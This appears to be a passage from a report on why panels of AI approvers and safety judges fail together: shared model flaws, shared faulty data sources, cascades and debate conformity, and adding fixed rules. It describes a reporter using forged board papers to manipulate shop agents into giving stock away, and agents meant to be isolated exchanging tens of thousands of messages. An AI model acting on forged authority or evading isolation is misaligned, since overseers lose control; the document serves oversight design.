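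The two studies also explain different outcomes: Kohli's percentage refers to the accuracy that a nine-member majority loses, and Yang's to how often two judges miss the same action. The choice of outcome changes the percentage even within one dataset. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs with similar human disagreement, which left shared difficulty as the only connection between the models. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty accounts for about 15 percent of the correlation between pairs of models. It accounts for only 6.8 percent of the lost accuracy.

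How finely a study measures difficulty also matters. Kohli's hardest group contained 333 sentence pairs, and all nine models were wrong on 36 of them. Even if each model had been wrong on half the pairs, nine independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one, on average. Difficulty could still explain the shared errors, because some pairs in the group may have been hard for nearly every model and others for hardly any, which a group average conceals. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, difficulty's share rose from 6.8 to 13.5 percent.

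Yang's estimate also depended on such choices. When the outside checkers were all language models, the share explained by difficulty was 53.9 or 61.8 percent, depending on whether a referral to a person counted as stopping the action. Adding a set of fixed rules to the checkers lowered these figures to 31.8 and 48.1 percent, because the rules' mistakes are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true share, and that the part that difficulty doesn't explain isn't proof of a shared flaw.

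Kohli's data contain some direct signs of a shared flaw. In about half of the 51 cases that the whole panel got wrong, the mistake was seeing a contradiction where there was none, although only 16.5 percent of all the sentence pairs were contradictions. A shared tendency to read contradictions into sentences would explain this better than difficulty alone. Yang looked for a specific weakness of this sort in how judges handled commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. The judges missed these together less often than other dangerous actions, but no pair of judges had more than three such joint failures.

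The cause matters to the manufacturer because it affects who could catch the panel's mistakes. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, only 5 came from the third of all pairs on which people agreed most, while 36 came from the most disputed third. A human reviewer would probably have corrected the panel on those 5, but might well have made the same choice as the models on the 36.

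## Approvers that rely on the same evidence

Suppose the manufacturer's three approvers run on models from three companies, and none of them has ever misread an invoice. If all three check the account number against the manufacturer's supplier list, and a fraudster has already changed the list, they will read it correctly and still approve the fraudulent payment.

The approvers in the last two sections failed together largely because their models had similar weaknesses. The approvers in this section fail together because they read the same faulty record, so a better model may not help. The record might be out of date, contain a mistyped number, or be forged.

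A panel may have fewer evidence sources than it appears to. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* that two interfaces may draw on the same copy of a database. One of the manufacturer's approvers might query the supplier list directly, another open an accounting dashboard, and a third use a search tool. If all three get their bank details from the same copy made last night, the panel has one evidence source.

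In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent needs a person's approval to change a database's structure from version 4 to version 5. The person withdraws the approval, but the interface the agent uses still shows it, as does a second interface that draws on the same data. Two approvers running on different models could both read the second interface and let the change through. The database's automatic check wouldn't stop them, because it covers technical compatibility, not approval. Only a separately maintained copy of the approval record would show the withdrawal.

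Some shared sources are harder to spot. If a clerk updated the supplier list from the fraudster's invoice, the two will match, but an approver that compares them is only checking the invoice against itself. An attacker can also reach several approvers at once by planting instructions in a document they all read.

### Three signers and one display

People with separate keys can fail in the same way. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet. According to the Oman Observer (2025), no single person could make a transfer, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off on this one.

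The signers reviewed the transfer through software from another company, Safe. The hackers had broken into Safe's systems and altered the page that Bybit's staff would see. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the page showed a routine transfer to the intended destination, while the underlying transaction sent the money to the hackers. Zhou said that all the signers had seen the same disguised page showing the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's system two minutes after the theft. Anyone who reopened the page later would presumably have found nothing wrong with it.

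The three signatures were genuine, so the wallet released the money. Bybit also had an AI system that inspected suspicious withdrawals. Security researcher Oded Vanunu explains in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can appear normal if the attacker gained access by deception.

A second source of evidence protects a panel only if someone has to consult it before approving. The signers could have looked at the transaction on their hardware devices, small gadgets that hold the keys, but Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis told the magazine that they approved it without checking its full details there. That check might not have been easy, since signing with such a device can hide a transaction's details, according to *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*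 (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits recommends running a separate checking program on another secure computer and comparing its hash of the transaction, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware device.

### Changing the model or changing the source

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a panel gains more from a second model or from a second source. They wrote 48 task templates, twelve each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access rights. Each template described an action, such as deleting files or restarting a job, and the conditions that had to hold for it to be safe. They generated ten versions of each template and put every version into six situations, which made 2,880 scenarios.

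In one situation, all the information was up to date. The other five each involved a fault, such as a stale source or a partly updated record. Each of these five had a 50 percent chance of involving a dangerous change and otherwise involved a harmless one, so the type of fault did not reveal the right answer.

The proposer read the system through one interface. The approvers could read a second interface that drew on the same upstream data, or a separate snapshot that lagged 10 percent of the time, independently of the other data.

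Each panel had two approvers, and both had to approve. The first was always the small model Qwen3-4B reading the second interface. The other was either the same model or Phi-4-mini, a small model from a different family, and it read either the same interface or the snapshot. Zheng and colleagues reserved 16 templates for the final test, in which two other small models proposed 849 unsafe actions. The table gives the percentage of these that each panel approved.

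| Situation | Same model, same source | Two models, same source | Same model, two sources | Two models, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposer's data stale | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Shared source stale | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Record partly updated | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Unclear whether an earlier attempt worked | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
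| All unsafe actions | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Changing only the source cut false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 33 to 48), while changing only the model cut them by 11.3 points (range 4 to 22). The source mattered most when the shared data was stale. A panel of two models then approved 81.7 percent of the unsafe actions if both read the shared data, but only 7.3 percent if one read the snapshot. When every source was degraded, the same change still left the rate at 41.4 percent, so the second source must be one that can be right when the first is wrong.

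Zheng and colleagues also report each approver's own error rate, so φ can be calculated for the unsafe actions. It was about 0.95 for two votes from the same model on the same source, 0.73 for two models on the same source, 0.25 for one model on two sources, and 0.20 when both differed. The 0.73 is much higher than the average of 0.39 that Kohli found among nine models judging sentences, so faulty data can apparently make two different models behave almost like one model.

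The result doesn't seem to depend on these particular models. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with simple programs instead of language models, and designed the programs so that their own mistakes were independent. Panels of two different programs approved 65.9 percent of unsafe actions when they shared a source and 22.8 percent when they didn't.

However, the snapshot was both separate from the shared data and usually more up to date. On its own, Phi-4-mini reading the snapshot approved 25.4 percent of the unsafe actions. Adding Qwen3-4B, which read the shared data, only reduced this to 22.9 percent, and when both models read the snapshot, they approved about 23 percent. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from letting an approver see fresher data, not from having two sources. Two sources are still useful to an operator that can't tell in advance which one will be wrong,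 but this experiment doesn't measure that benefit well because the snapshot was so often the better source.

The safest of the four panels also blocked many safe proposals. Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8 percent of safe proposals when it read the snapshot, compared with 26.5 percent for Qwen3-4B. With two models and two sources, 27.5 percent of all tasks ended safely without human help. The figure was 45.3 percent for one model with two sources and 55.7 percent with no approvers. Phi-4-mini's high rejection rate may also explain much of the drop from 80.5 to 41.4 percent when every source was degraded.

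Zheng and colleagues tested whether giving the proposer better data could replace the approvers. They let the proposer reconsider each of 192 unsafe proposals once. After it looked at the shared data again, 92.2 percent of the proposals were still unsafe. After it looked at the snapshot, 69.8 percent were still unsafe, so the proposer often went ahead even when it had evidence against the action.

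The exact percentages won't carry over to a real company. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop, and Zheng and colleagues chose the fault rates. Five of the six situations contained a fault, so the totals describe a system in which something is usually wrong. If the manufacturer's supplier list is stale or forged for only one invoice in a thousand, a second source will help much less on average, though it may help just as much on that one invoice. In a smaller test on a live database, the panel with a separate source also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

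The advantage disappeared when Zheng and colleagues moved to financial documents. They took 240 questions about figures in company reports and corrupted some of the tables. Qwen3-4B approved 17 percent of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted tables and 20 percent when it read the correct ones. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. The proposer had answered 43.3 percent of the questions incorrectly even with intact tables, so many of its mistakes had nothing to do with bad data. A correct table doesn't much help an approver that can't work out whether the answer follows from it. This matters for the manufacturer, whose approvers also interpret financial documents, although a larger model would probably read them better.

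### Why the votes can't reveal their own origins

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that when three agents approve an action, an operator cannot in general tell from the approvals and the reasons for them whether the agents relied on one source or three. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

Suppose that an invoice is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent, that each approver is right 70 percent of the time, and that two approvers judge the invoice to be genuine. If the second vote is just a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the invoice is genuine is 70 percent. If the two approvers are independent, the probability is

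0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5 percent

The operator sees the same two votes in both cases, so any single probability it assigns will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. No other way of counting the votes can fix this, because the votes don't contain the information that distinguishes the cases. An operator with only the votes may therefore not know how much to trust them.

Bara also applies a standard result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let Θ be the truth about the supplier, E a piece of evidence, and Y all the reports that agents produce from that evidence alone. Then

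I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reports can't together reveal more about the supplier than the evidence does. A hundred approvers that know nothing except what is in the altered supplier list can't discover that the account belongs to a fraudster.

Real approvers also know things that are not in the evidence they share. One might have learned in training that the new account's bank code belongs to a country where the supplier has no business, and so reject the payment. Bara therefore counts what a model learned in training as another source of evidence, so using a different model can sometimes help even when all the approvers read the same document.

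Rereading a document isn't always useless either, because the first reader may have made a mistake. Bara measured how much it helps by having a small language model read short invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave three figures that the model had to combine into a total, and the memo's own total was somewhat different from the true revenue. If m agents read one memo and average their answers, the variance of the result around the truth is

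σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

Here σ² is the variance of the memo's own error, ν² is the variance of an agent's error in reading the memo, and γ is the correlation between different agents' reading errors. Only the last term shrinks as more agents read the memo. Using a different model for some of the readings could lower γ but would not change σ².

Bara estimated σ² at about 2,519, ν² at about 5,108 and γ at 0.72. These estimates give a single reading a variance of 7,627, and even unlimited readings can't reduce the variance below 6,191. Thirty-two readings of one memo are equivalent to about 1.2 independent readings, by the same formula used for the effective number of votes.

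Someone who mistakes these readings for independent evidence will become far too confident. Bara used them to calculate ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 94 percent of the time with one reading, but only 26.3 percent of the time with 32 readings of the same memo treated as independent. With 16 readings from 16 separate memos, they contained it 92.7 percent of the time. Using separate memos averaged out both the memos' errors and the model's reading errors, because the model didn't consistently make the same mistake from one memo to the next.

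Checking whether approvers' explanations sound alike may not reveal whether they share sources. Bara tested a program that took four reports at a time, grouped those with similar explanations, and counted each group as one source. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary, without changing the evidence or the answers, raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Increasing the real number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04, which was within the margin of error.

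This test was deliberately artificial and covered only one grouping method, and all of Bara's experiments used a single small model and one type of invented memo. A better program might extract more information from the text. But if its approvers give three very different explanations, the manufacturer still shouldn't assume they checked three different things.

### Keeping a record of origins

Since the votes don't contain this information, the system has to record it separately. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every tool attach to each result an identifier for the evidence, the upstream system it came from, when the tool observed it, whether any of it is missing, and whether the source was working properly. An approval gate can then treat checks that depend on the same upstream system as able to fail together, even if the approvers run on different models.

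For the $250,000 invoice, such a record might show that all three approvers took the bank details from the supplier list, that the entry had changed two days earlier, and that the change came from an email sent with the invoice. The gate could count the three approvals as one check and hold the payment until someone called the supplier on the phone number in the original contract. That number predates the fraud, so it can be right even if everything sent with the invoice is wrong.

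Bara describes several limits of this kind of record. It can show that two approvers shared a source, but it can't prove that they didn't, because two separate databases might both contain a figure copied from the same document before anyone kept track. The record also doesn't show how much less a second vote on shared evidence is worth. That depends on how often the approvers misread the evidence and whether they misread it in the same way.

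Content from a genuine source can still be false. The altered page at Bybit came from Safe's system, so a record of origins would have listed Safe, a familiar and trusted supplier. But the record would also have shown that three signatures depended on one page.

If the gate gives more weight to separate sources, a fraudster has a reason to corrupt the record by making one source look like several, for example by putting the same false account number on a website, in an email and in a PDF. Zheng and colleagues gave their system correct information about where each piece of data came from. They didn't test a way to find that information automatically or to protect the record from forgery, and Bara also leaves the forgery problem open.

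### Forged board papers in a newsroom

A forged document can also mislead agents about who has the authority to approve. After testing its shop agents on its own employees, Anthropic put them in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to see how they would handle adversarial customers outside its control. Stern (2025) describes what happened in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which To Vima also carries.

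Claudius, the shop agent, at first worked alone and gave away nearly all its stock. Anthropic then introduced a newer version of Claudius, along with Seymour Cash, the CEO agent from the office trial. Cash ended the giveaways, and for a while Claudius refused to lower its prices.

A reporter, Katherine Long, then showed Claudius a document that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also made up notes of a board meeting. According to these papers, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and the two agents discussed it. Cash accepted the supposed board decision, and everything in the shop became free again.

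Someone who wanted free snacks supplied the papers, which took away the authority of the one agent whose job was to refuse such requests. The agents could have exposed the forgery by asking Andon Labs, which had set up the shop and would have known whether it had a board. An approval gate could prevent this trick by taking its list of approvers only from settings that customers can't change, so that a document submitted with a request couldn't remove an approver.

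The forged papers may not fully explain the failure. Claudius and Cash ran on the same base model, so they may have been easy to fool in the same way. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had so many instructions and conversations in its context that it lost track of its goals. Cash also learned of the board's supposed decision from Claudius and gave in only after the two had discussed it, so Claudius's acceptance of the papers may have influenced Cash as much as the papers did.

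## Approvers that read each other's answers

The manufacturer's approvers could influence one another, as Claudius may have influenced Cash, even if they run on different models and consult different records.

Approvers that vote in isolation read the invoice and the evidence but not the other votes. Approvers that deliberate read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their votes. In a chain, each approver reads the previous verdicts, as when a payment request goes from desk to desk with the earlier signatures attached.

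### How a chain turns three votes into one

In the earlier example, three independent approvers each wrongly approve 5 percent of fraudulent invoices and wrongly reject 10 percent of genuine ones. If they vote in isolation, all three approve a fraudulent invoice one time in 8,000. They could instead vote in a chain, where each starts by assigning equal probability to fraud and a genuine change of bank, then votes for whichever seems more likely given the evidence and the earlier votes.

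The first approver wrongly approves a forged invoice. The second sees signs of fraud. But it knows that an approval is 18 times as likely for a genuine invoice as for a fraudulent one, while a finding of fraud is only 9.5 times as likely for a fraudulent invoice as for a genuine one (95 percent against 10). It concludes that the invoice is 18/9.5, or 1.9, times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent, and approves it. The third approver reasons the same way. The file shows three approvals, but the panel approves 5 percent of fraudulent invoices, the same share as the first approver would alone.

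This is called an information cascade. Each approver acts sensibly on what it knows, but the second one's suspicion is never recorded. The instructions can prevent this particular cascade. An approver told that paying a fraudster is at least twice as bad as delaying a supplier would reject the invoice.

If approvals and rejections are equally reliable, a cascade takes slightly longer to start. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) shows that agents follow their own judgment until one option leads by two votes, after which every later agent joins the leading side. Suppose each agent's own judgment is right 80 percent of the time. The first two agents are both wrong in 4 percent of cases and both right in 64 percent. If they split, the next two face the same odds. The cascade is therefore wrong in 5.9 percent of cases (0.04/(0.04 + 0.64)), however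 long the chain is. A majority of seven independent agents would be wrong in 3.3 percent.

Language models follow earlier votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), models from several companies voted on which of their answers was best. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time when the models could see the votes already cast, and 54.1 percent of the time when they couldn't. Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their choice.

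*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw no information about other agents' choices, while 16 groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations. Half of those 16 groups also saw the list sorted by popularity. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' popularity in the isolated group did. This was true for all 13 models with the sorted list and for 12 of them without it.

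More capable models were less prone to this, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected almost none. However, large models that share misconceptions would also agree and leave errors uncorrected, even if they didn't copy each other. The songs, meanwhile, had no right answer, so an agent had less reason to disagree with the others. An operator can test its own models by running the same cases once with the earlier votes visible and once with them hidden.

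### Passing on observations without verdicts

A later approver may need to know what earlier ones found. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested what happens when the later approver also learns their conclusions. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report. The software had planted a defect at one of the first five steps, and an auditor running on a different model had to identify that step.

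When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor reading their reports found it in only 4.1 percent of cases. Guessing would have found it in 20 percent, and the same auditor found it in 60.3 percent when given the original documents. Arslan then deleted the one clause in each report that named the suspected step but kept the agent's observations, and the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2 percent.

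When one of the agents had named the right step, deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. By these figures, hiding the conclusions improves overall accuracy if the agents all miss the right step in more than about 26 percent of cases. In a second test, on software delivery, hiding correct conclusions did not clearly lower accuracy. The manufacturer could therefore show a later approver that "the bank details changed two days ago" and omit "approved".

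### What discussion can add

Sealed votes can also waste information. Suppose one approver notices that the email with the invoice came from an address with one letter changed. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two can outvote it. If it tells them what it saw, they can compare the addresses themselves and reject the payment.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of three agents make arithmetic mistakes and answer 17, while the third correctly answers 13. After reading one another's working, the first two correct themselves. In the paper's tests, exchanging answers raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from 43 to 79 percent on a broad knowledge test and from 3 to 54 percent on competition mathematics. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 gained no more than two percentage points on any test.

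A model that can solve 3 percent of the competition problems alone probably can't verify the solutions to half of them, so it may often have copied a stronger agent's answer. Copying makes the weaker agent more accurate, but its vote then adds little to the stronger agent's.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for debating agents to reach a decision. Under a voting rule, they choose among the proposed solutions. Under a consensus rule, they refine a solution until enough of them accept it. Voting did 13.2 percent better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8 percent better on knowledge tasks. This may be because reasoning mistakes differ from agent to agent, so a majority can outvote them, while an agent that knows a fact can tell the others. The researchers also tried having every agent draft its own solution before any exchange, to keep the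 agents' reasoning distinct.

The approvers have to both know how companies confirm a change of account and reason about whether this supplier's story makes sense, so these results don't settle which rule would suit them.

### How much of debate's gain comes from the vote

Many systems let agents debate and then take a majority vote, so it is easy to credit the debate with an improvement that the vote alone would have produced. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two separately. Five agents running the same small model answered questions from seven tests on arithmetic, medicine, logic and other subjects. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

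| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate, then vote | Five rounds of debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, a short debate did worse than voting only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76 percent. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2 percent and debate 73.4 percent. So the results don't show that a short debate is generally harmful, but on those six tests it took more computation than a vote to reach about the same accuracy.

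Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. Let A be an agent's total tally and p the share that belongs to the right answer. If n peers each give the right answer with the same probability p, the expected share after one round is

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

The share may rise or fall for a particular agent, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

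The result depends on peers being, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, which isn't true when a weak agent listens to a strong one. The agents in this model also count answers without judging the reasons for them, so the model leaves out the main argument for discussion, which is that one agent can point out an error and the others can verify it.

Another of their experiments suggests how much verification could add. Once an agent's answer matched the answer key, the software locked it, while the other agents could still change theirs. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 82.9 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for voting alone. A real approval gate has no answer key, but it can sometimes check a specific claim, such as whether the sender's address matches the one in the contract.

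### Telling persuasion from conformity

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may have recognized an error, given in to the majority, or changed its mind merely because someone asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, after seeing only their answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

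The agents changed 37 percent of their answers without seeing anyone else's. Of the answers they kept in that condition, they changed 29.3 percent to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

These changes improved the group's decisions only slightly. The majority was right on 76.2 percent of all questions at first. This rose to 77.35 percent after the agents reconsidered alone, and to the same figure after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made the majority right instead of wrong on 107 questions and wrong instead of right on another 107, while using 57 percent more text.

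Hao and colleagues also gave agents constructed sets of four peer answers to test how accuracy depended on the number of correct peers. With no correct peer, agents were right 5.6 percent of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0 percent, two to 61.2 percent and three to 89.2 percent. The manufacturer would most want discussion to work when only one approver has spotted the fraud, but a single correct peer rarely led these agents to the right answer.

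A wrong answer can also spread between agents, especially when it comes with a plausible explanation. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4 percent of the time without an explanation and 87.0 percent of the time with a plausible but false one, on questions chosen because it seemed easy to sway on them. Adding the explanation raised the rate from 20.0 to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4 to 54.4 percent for Qwen3-Plus. An approver that believes a fraudster's story may therefore repeat it convincingly to the others. When the agents most likely to switch answers were told to think independently, they resisted good corrections as well as bad ones, and their accuracy didn't detectably improve.

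### When a dispute ends in the wrong agreement

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate. Each model answered alone, then revised its answer over three rounds after reading summaries of the others' responses. Voting after the debate was more accurate than voting without it, so discussion may help more when the agents run on different models than it did in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

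The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9 percent) all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The figure was 34.8 percent for law and 12.1 percent for mathematics. The models agreed from the start on the other 2,195 questions, and only 117 of those (5.3 percent) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. A gate that receives only the final vote can't distinguish a 3–0 result that began as a disagreement from one that didn't.

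The disputed questions were probably harder, so the debate may not have caused all these errors. But it did remove the disagreement that would have signaled a possible error. The models' stated probabilities still provided some of that signal. Referring a case to a person whenever the leading answer's average probability was below 95 percent would have caught 79.4 percent of the unanimous errors, but it would also have referred 26.8 percent of the unanimous correct answers.

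*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had worked together on a task that failed. The agents voted privately, at different stages of a discussion, on which agent, device or person had caused the failure. When they voted after reviewing the case alone, they did better than a single outside judge in all nine combinations of models and test cases, by up to 50 percentage points. When they shared their reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning one another broke up this agreement but didn't restore the accuracy of the independent votes.

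Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that such a task, unlike arithmetic, has no verifiable answer on which a discussion can converge. Approvers deciding whether a supplier really changed banks are in a similar position until someone calls the supplier.

### Sealed votes before and after a discussion

The manufacturer can let the approvers discuss an invoice without losing the information in their first votes. Each approver first examines the $250,000 invoice alone and submits a vote, a probability that the invoice is genuine, and the facts it relied on. The gate stores these answers before it shows any approver what the others submitted.

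The gate then circulates the facts and their sources, but not the votes, the count or the approvers' names. Names can affect the result. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, the group chose GPT-5's answer in 40.9 percent of tasks when the voters were identified and 29.8 percent when they were anonymous. An approver that objects to the payment has to point to something the others can check, such as the altered email address. Finally, each approver submits a second sealed vote, with a reason for any change, and the gate stores it beside the first.

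The first round shows how many approvers reached the same conclusion without influencing one another. The second shows whether an approver who raised an objection convinced the others or dropped it. With a 2-of-3 rule, the manufacturer might respond as follows.

| First vote | Second vote | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for payment | Not needed | Nobody found a problem alone | Pay |
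| 2–1 for payment | 0–3 | The objection convinced the others | Block |
| 2–1 for payment | 3–0 | The objector gave way | Refer to a person, unless a checked fact answered the objection |
| 1–2 against payment | 3–0 | Discussion reversed the majority | Block, or start again with new evidence |

Under these rules, discussion can stop some fraudulent payments that the first vote would have allowed, but it can't release a payment that the first vote blocked. A genuine supplier may therefore have to wait for payment even after the approvers have correctly settled their disagreement. None of the experiments above tested this whole procedure on payments.

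The first votes are also the right ones for calculating the correlation between approvers' errors, because the second votes partly reflect the approvers' influence on one another.

All of this depends on the approvers casting their first votes separately, and telling them not to confer doesn't ensure that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The manufacturer's software therefore has to block every route between approvers, including direct messages, shared files and logs, until the gate has stored the first votes.

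## Adding rules, database checks and people to the vote

Sealed votes keep the manufacturer's approvers from copying one another, but all three are still language models, which often make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers. The manufacturer could add checks that work differently. A fixed rule could hold any payment to an account changed in the past 30 days, the payment database could reject a second payment for the same invoice, and an employee could call the supplier. A fraudster's convincing email would have no effect on the rule or the database, and the phone call might expose the fraud.

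### Fixed rules beside model judges

Yang tested whether fixed rules and language models miss different dangerous actions. The test set contained 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might take, such as commands that delete data or expose a password. The right response was to block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180.

The 174 rules were text patterns that matched certain characters in a proposed command. Four judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, read the same commands. The rules and the judges could give the same four verdicts: allow, warn, block or refer to a person. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

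| Pair | Each missed alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The rules and Opus missed the same action about as often as independent checks would. These figures count a referral to a person as a catch, while the slightly higher count given earlier for the two judges treated a referral as a failure.

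Yang expresses the results in "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, all with the same typical miss rate, that would together miss as many actions as the real checks did. If P is the share of dangerous actions that every check missed, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product), then

n = ln P / ln g

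For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and P is 0.0125, which gives a score of 2.06. Two independent checks would score 2. Haiku and Opus score 1.32. Unlike the effective number of votes, this measure depends directly on how often all the checks fail at once.

Two equally accurate checks that always missed the same actions would score 1. If the checks differ in accuracy, the lowest possible score is higher. Suppose one check misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, another misses 80 percent, and the second misses everything that the first does. The second check then adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.82. A score near 2 is a good sign only if it is well above the minimum for that pair. For the rules and Opus, the minimum is 1.06.

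The other pairs followed the same pattern. When a referral to a person counts as a miss, the rules paired with any one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09, while any two judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44. By the same count, the rules and one judge together missed between 7 and 14 of the 560 dangerous actions, depending on the judge, while all four judges together missed 19. When a referral counts as a catch, the four judges missed only 5, largely because GPT-5.5 referred 47 dangerous actions to a person. An operator can count those as catches only if someone is available to review them and decides correctly.

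For each possible panel of three judges, Yang also counted how many of the panel's misses an additional check would catch. With referrals again counted as failures, the rules caught 17 to 28, and a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a panel of three judges. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7 percent of the dangerous actions on its own, but caught two or three of the actions that each panel missed.

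Different kinds of checks can also raise different false alarms. The rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those 17. If a gate stops every action that either the rules or a judge flags, the number of harmless actions it stops will therefore be nearly the sum of their separate false alarms.

### Where the rules stop working

The rules had an advantage on most of the test set. Yang helped develop them, and 300 of the actions came from the collection used to tune them. Another 630 came from a collection the project team wrote later, adding a new rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6 percent of the dangerous actions in each of these collections. They missed 52.9 percent (46 of 87) in the remaining collection, which covered areas they weren't designed for, such as cloud accounts and databases. A check with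 that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions a judge misses, even if the two fail independently.

The rules also did worse on a collection of risky commands from another team. They missed 431 of 558, while individual judges missed between 336 and 407. The pairs of rules and judges scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Even on the main test set, Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges, but the estimates were too imprecise for the statistical test to establish that they were independent.

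None of the test actions came from an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. For example, a fraudster who learns about the manufacturer's 30-day rule could change the account number and wait until day 31 to send the invoice.

Many requirements can't become text patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions that developers write in a file called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An automated classifier estimated that the agent's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6 percent of these instructions, and a comparison with human labels indicated that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can block a particular command, file or website, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

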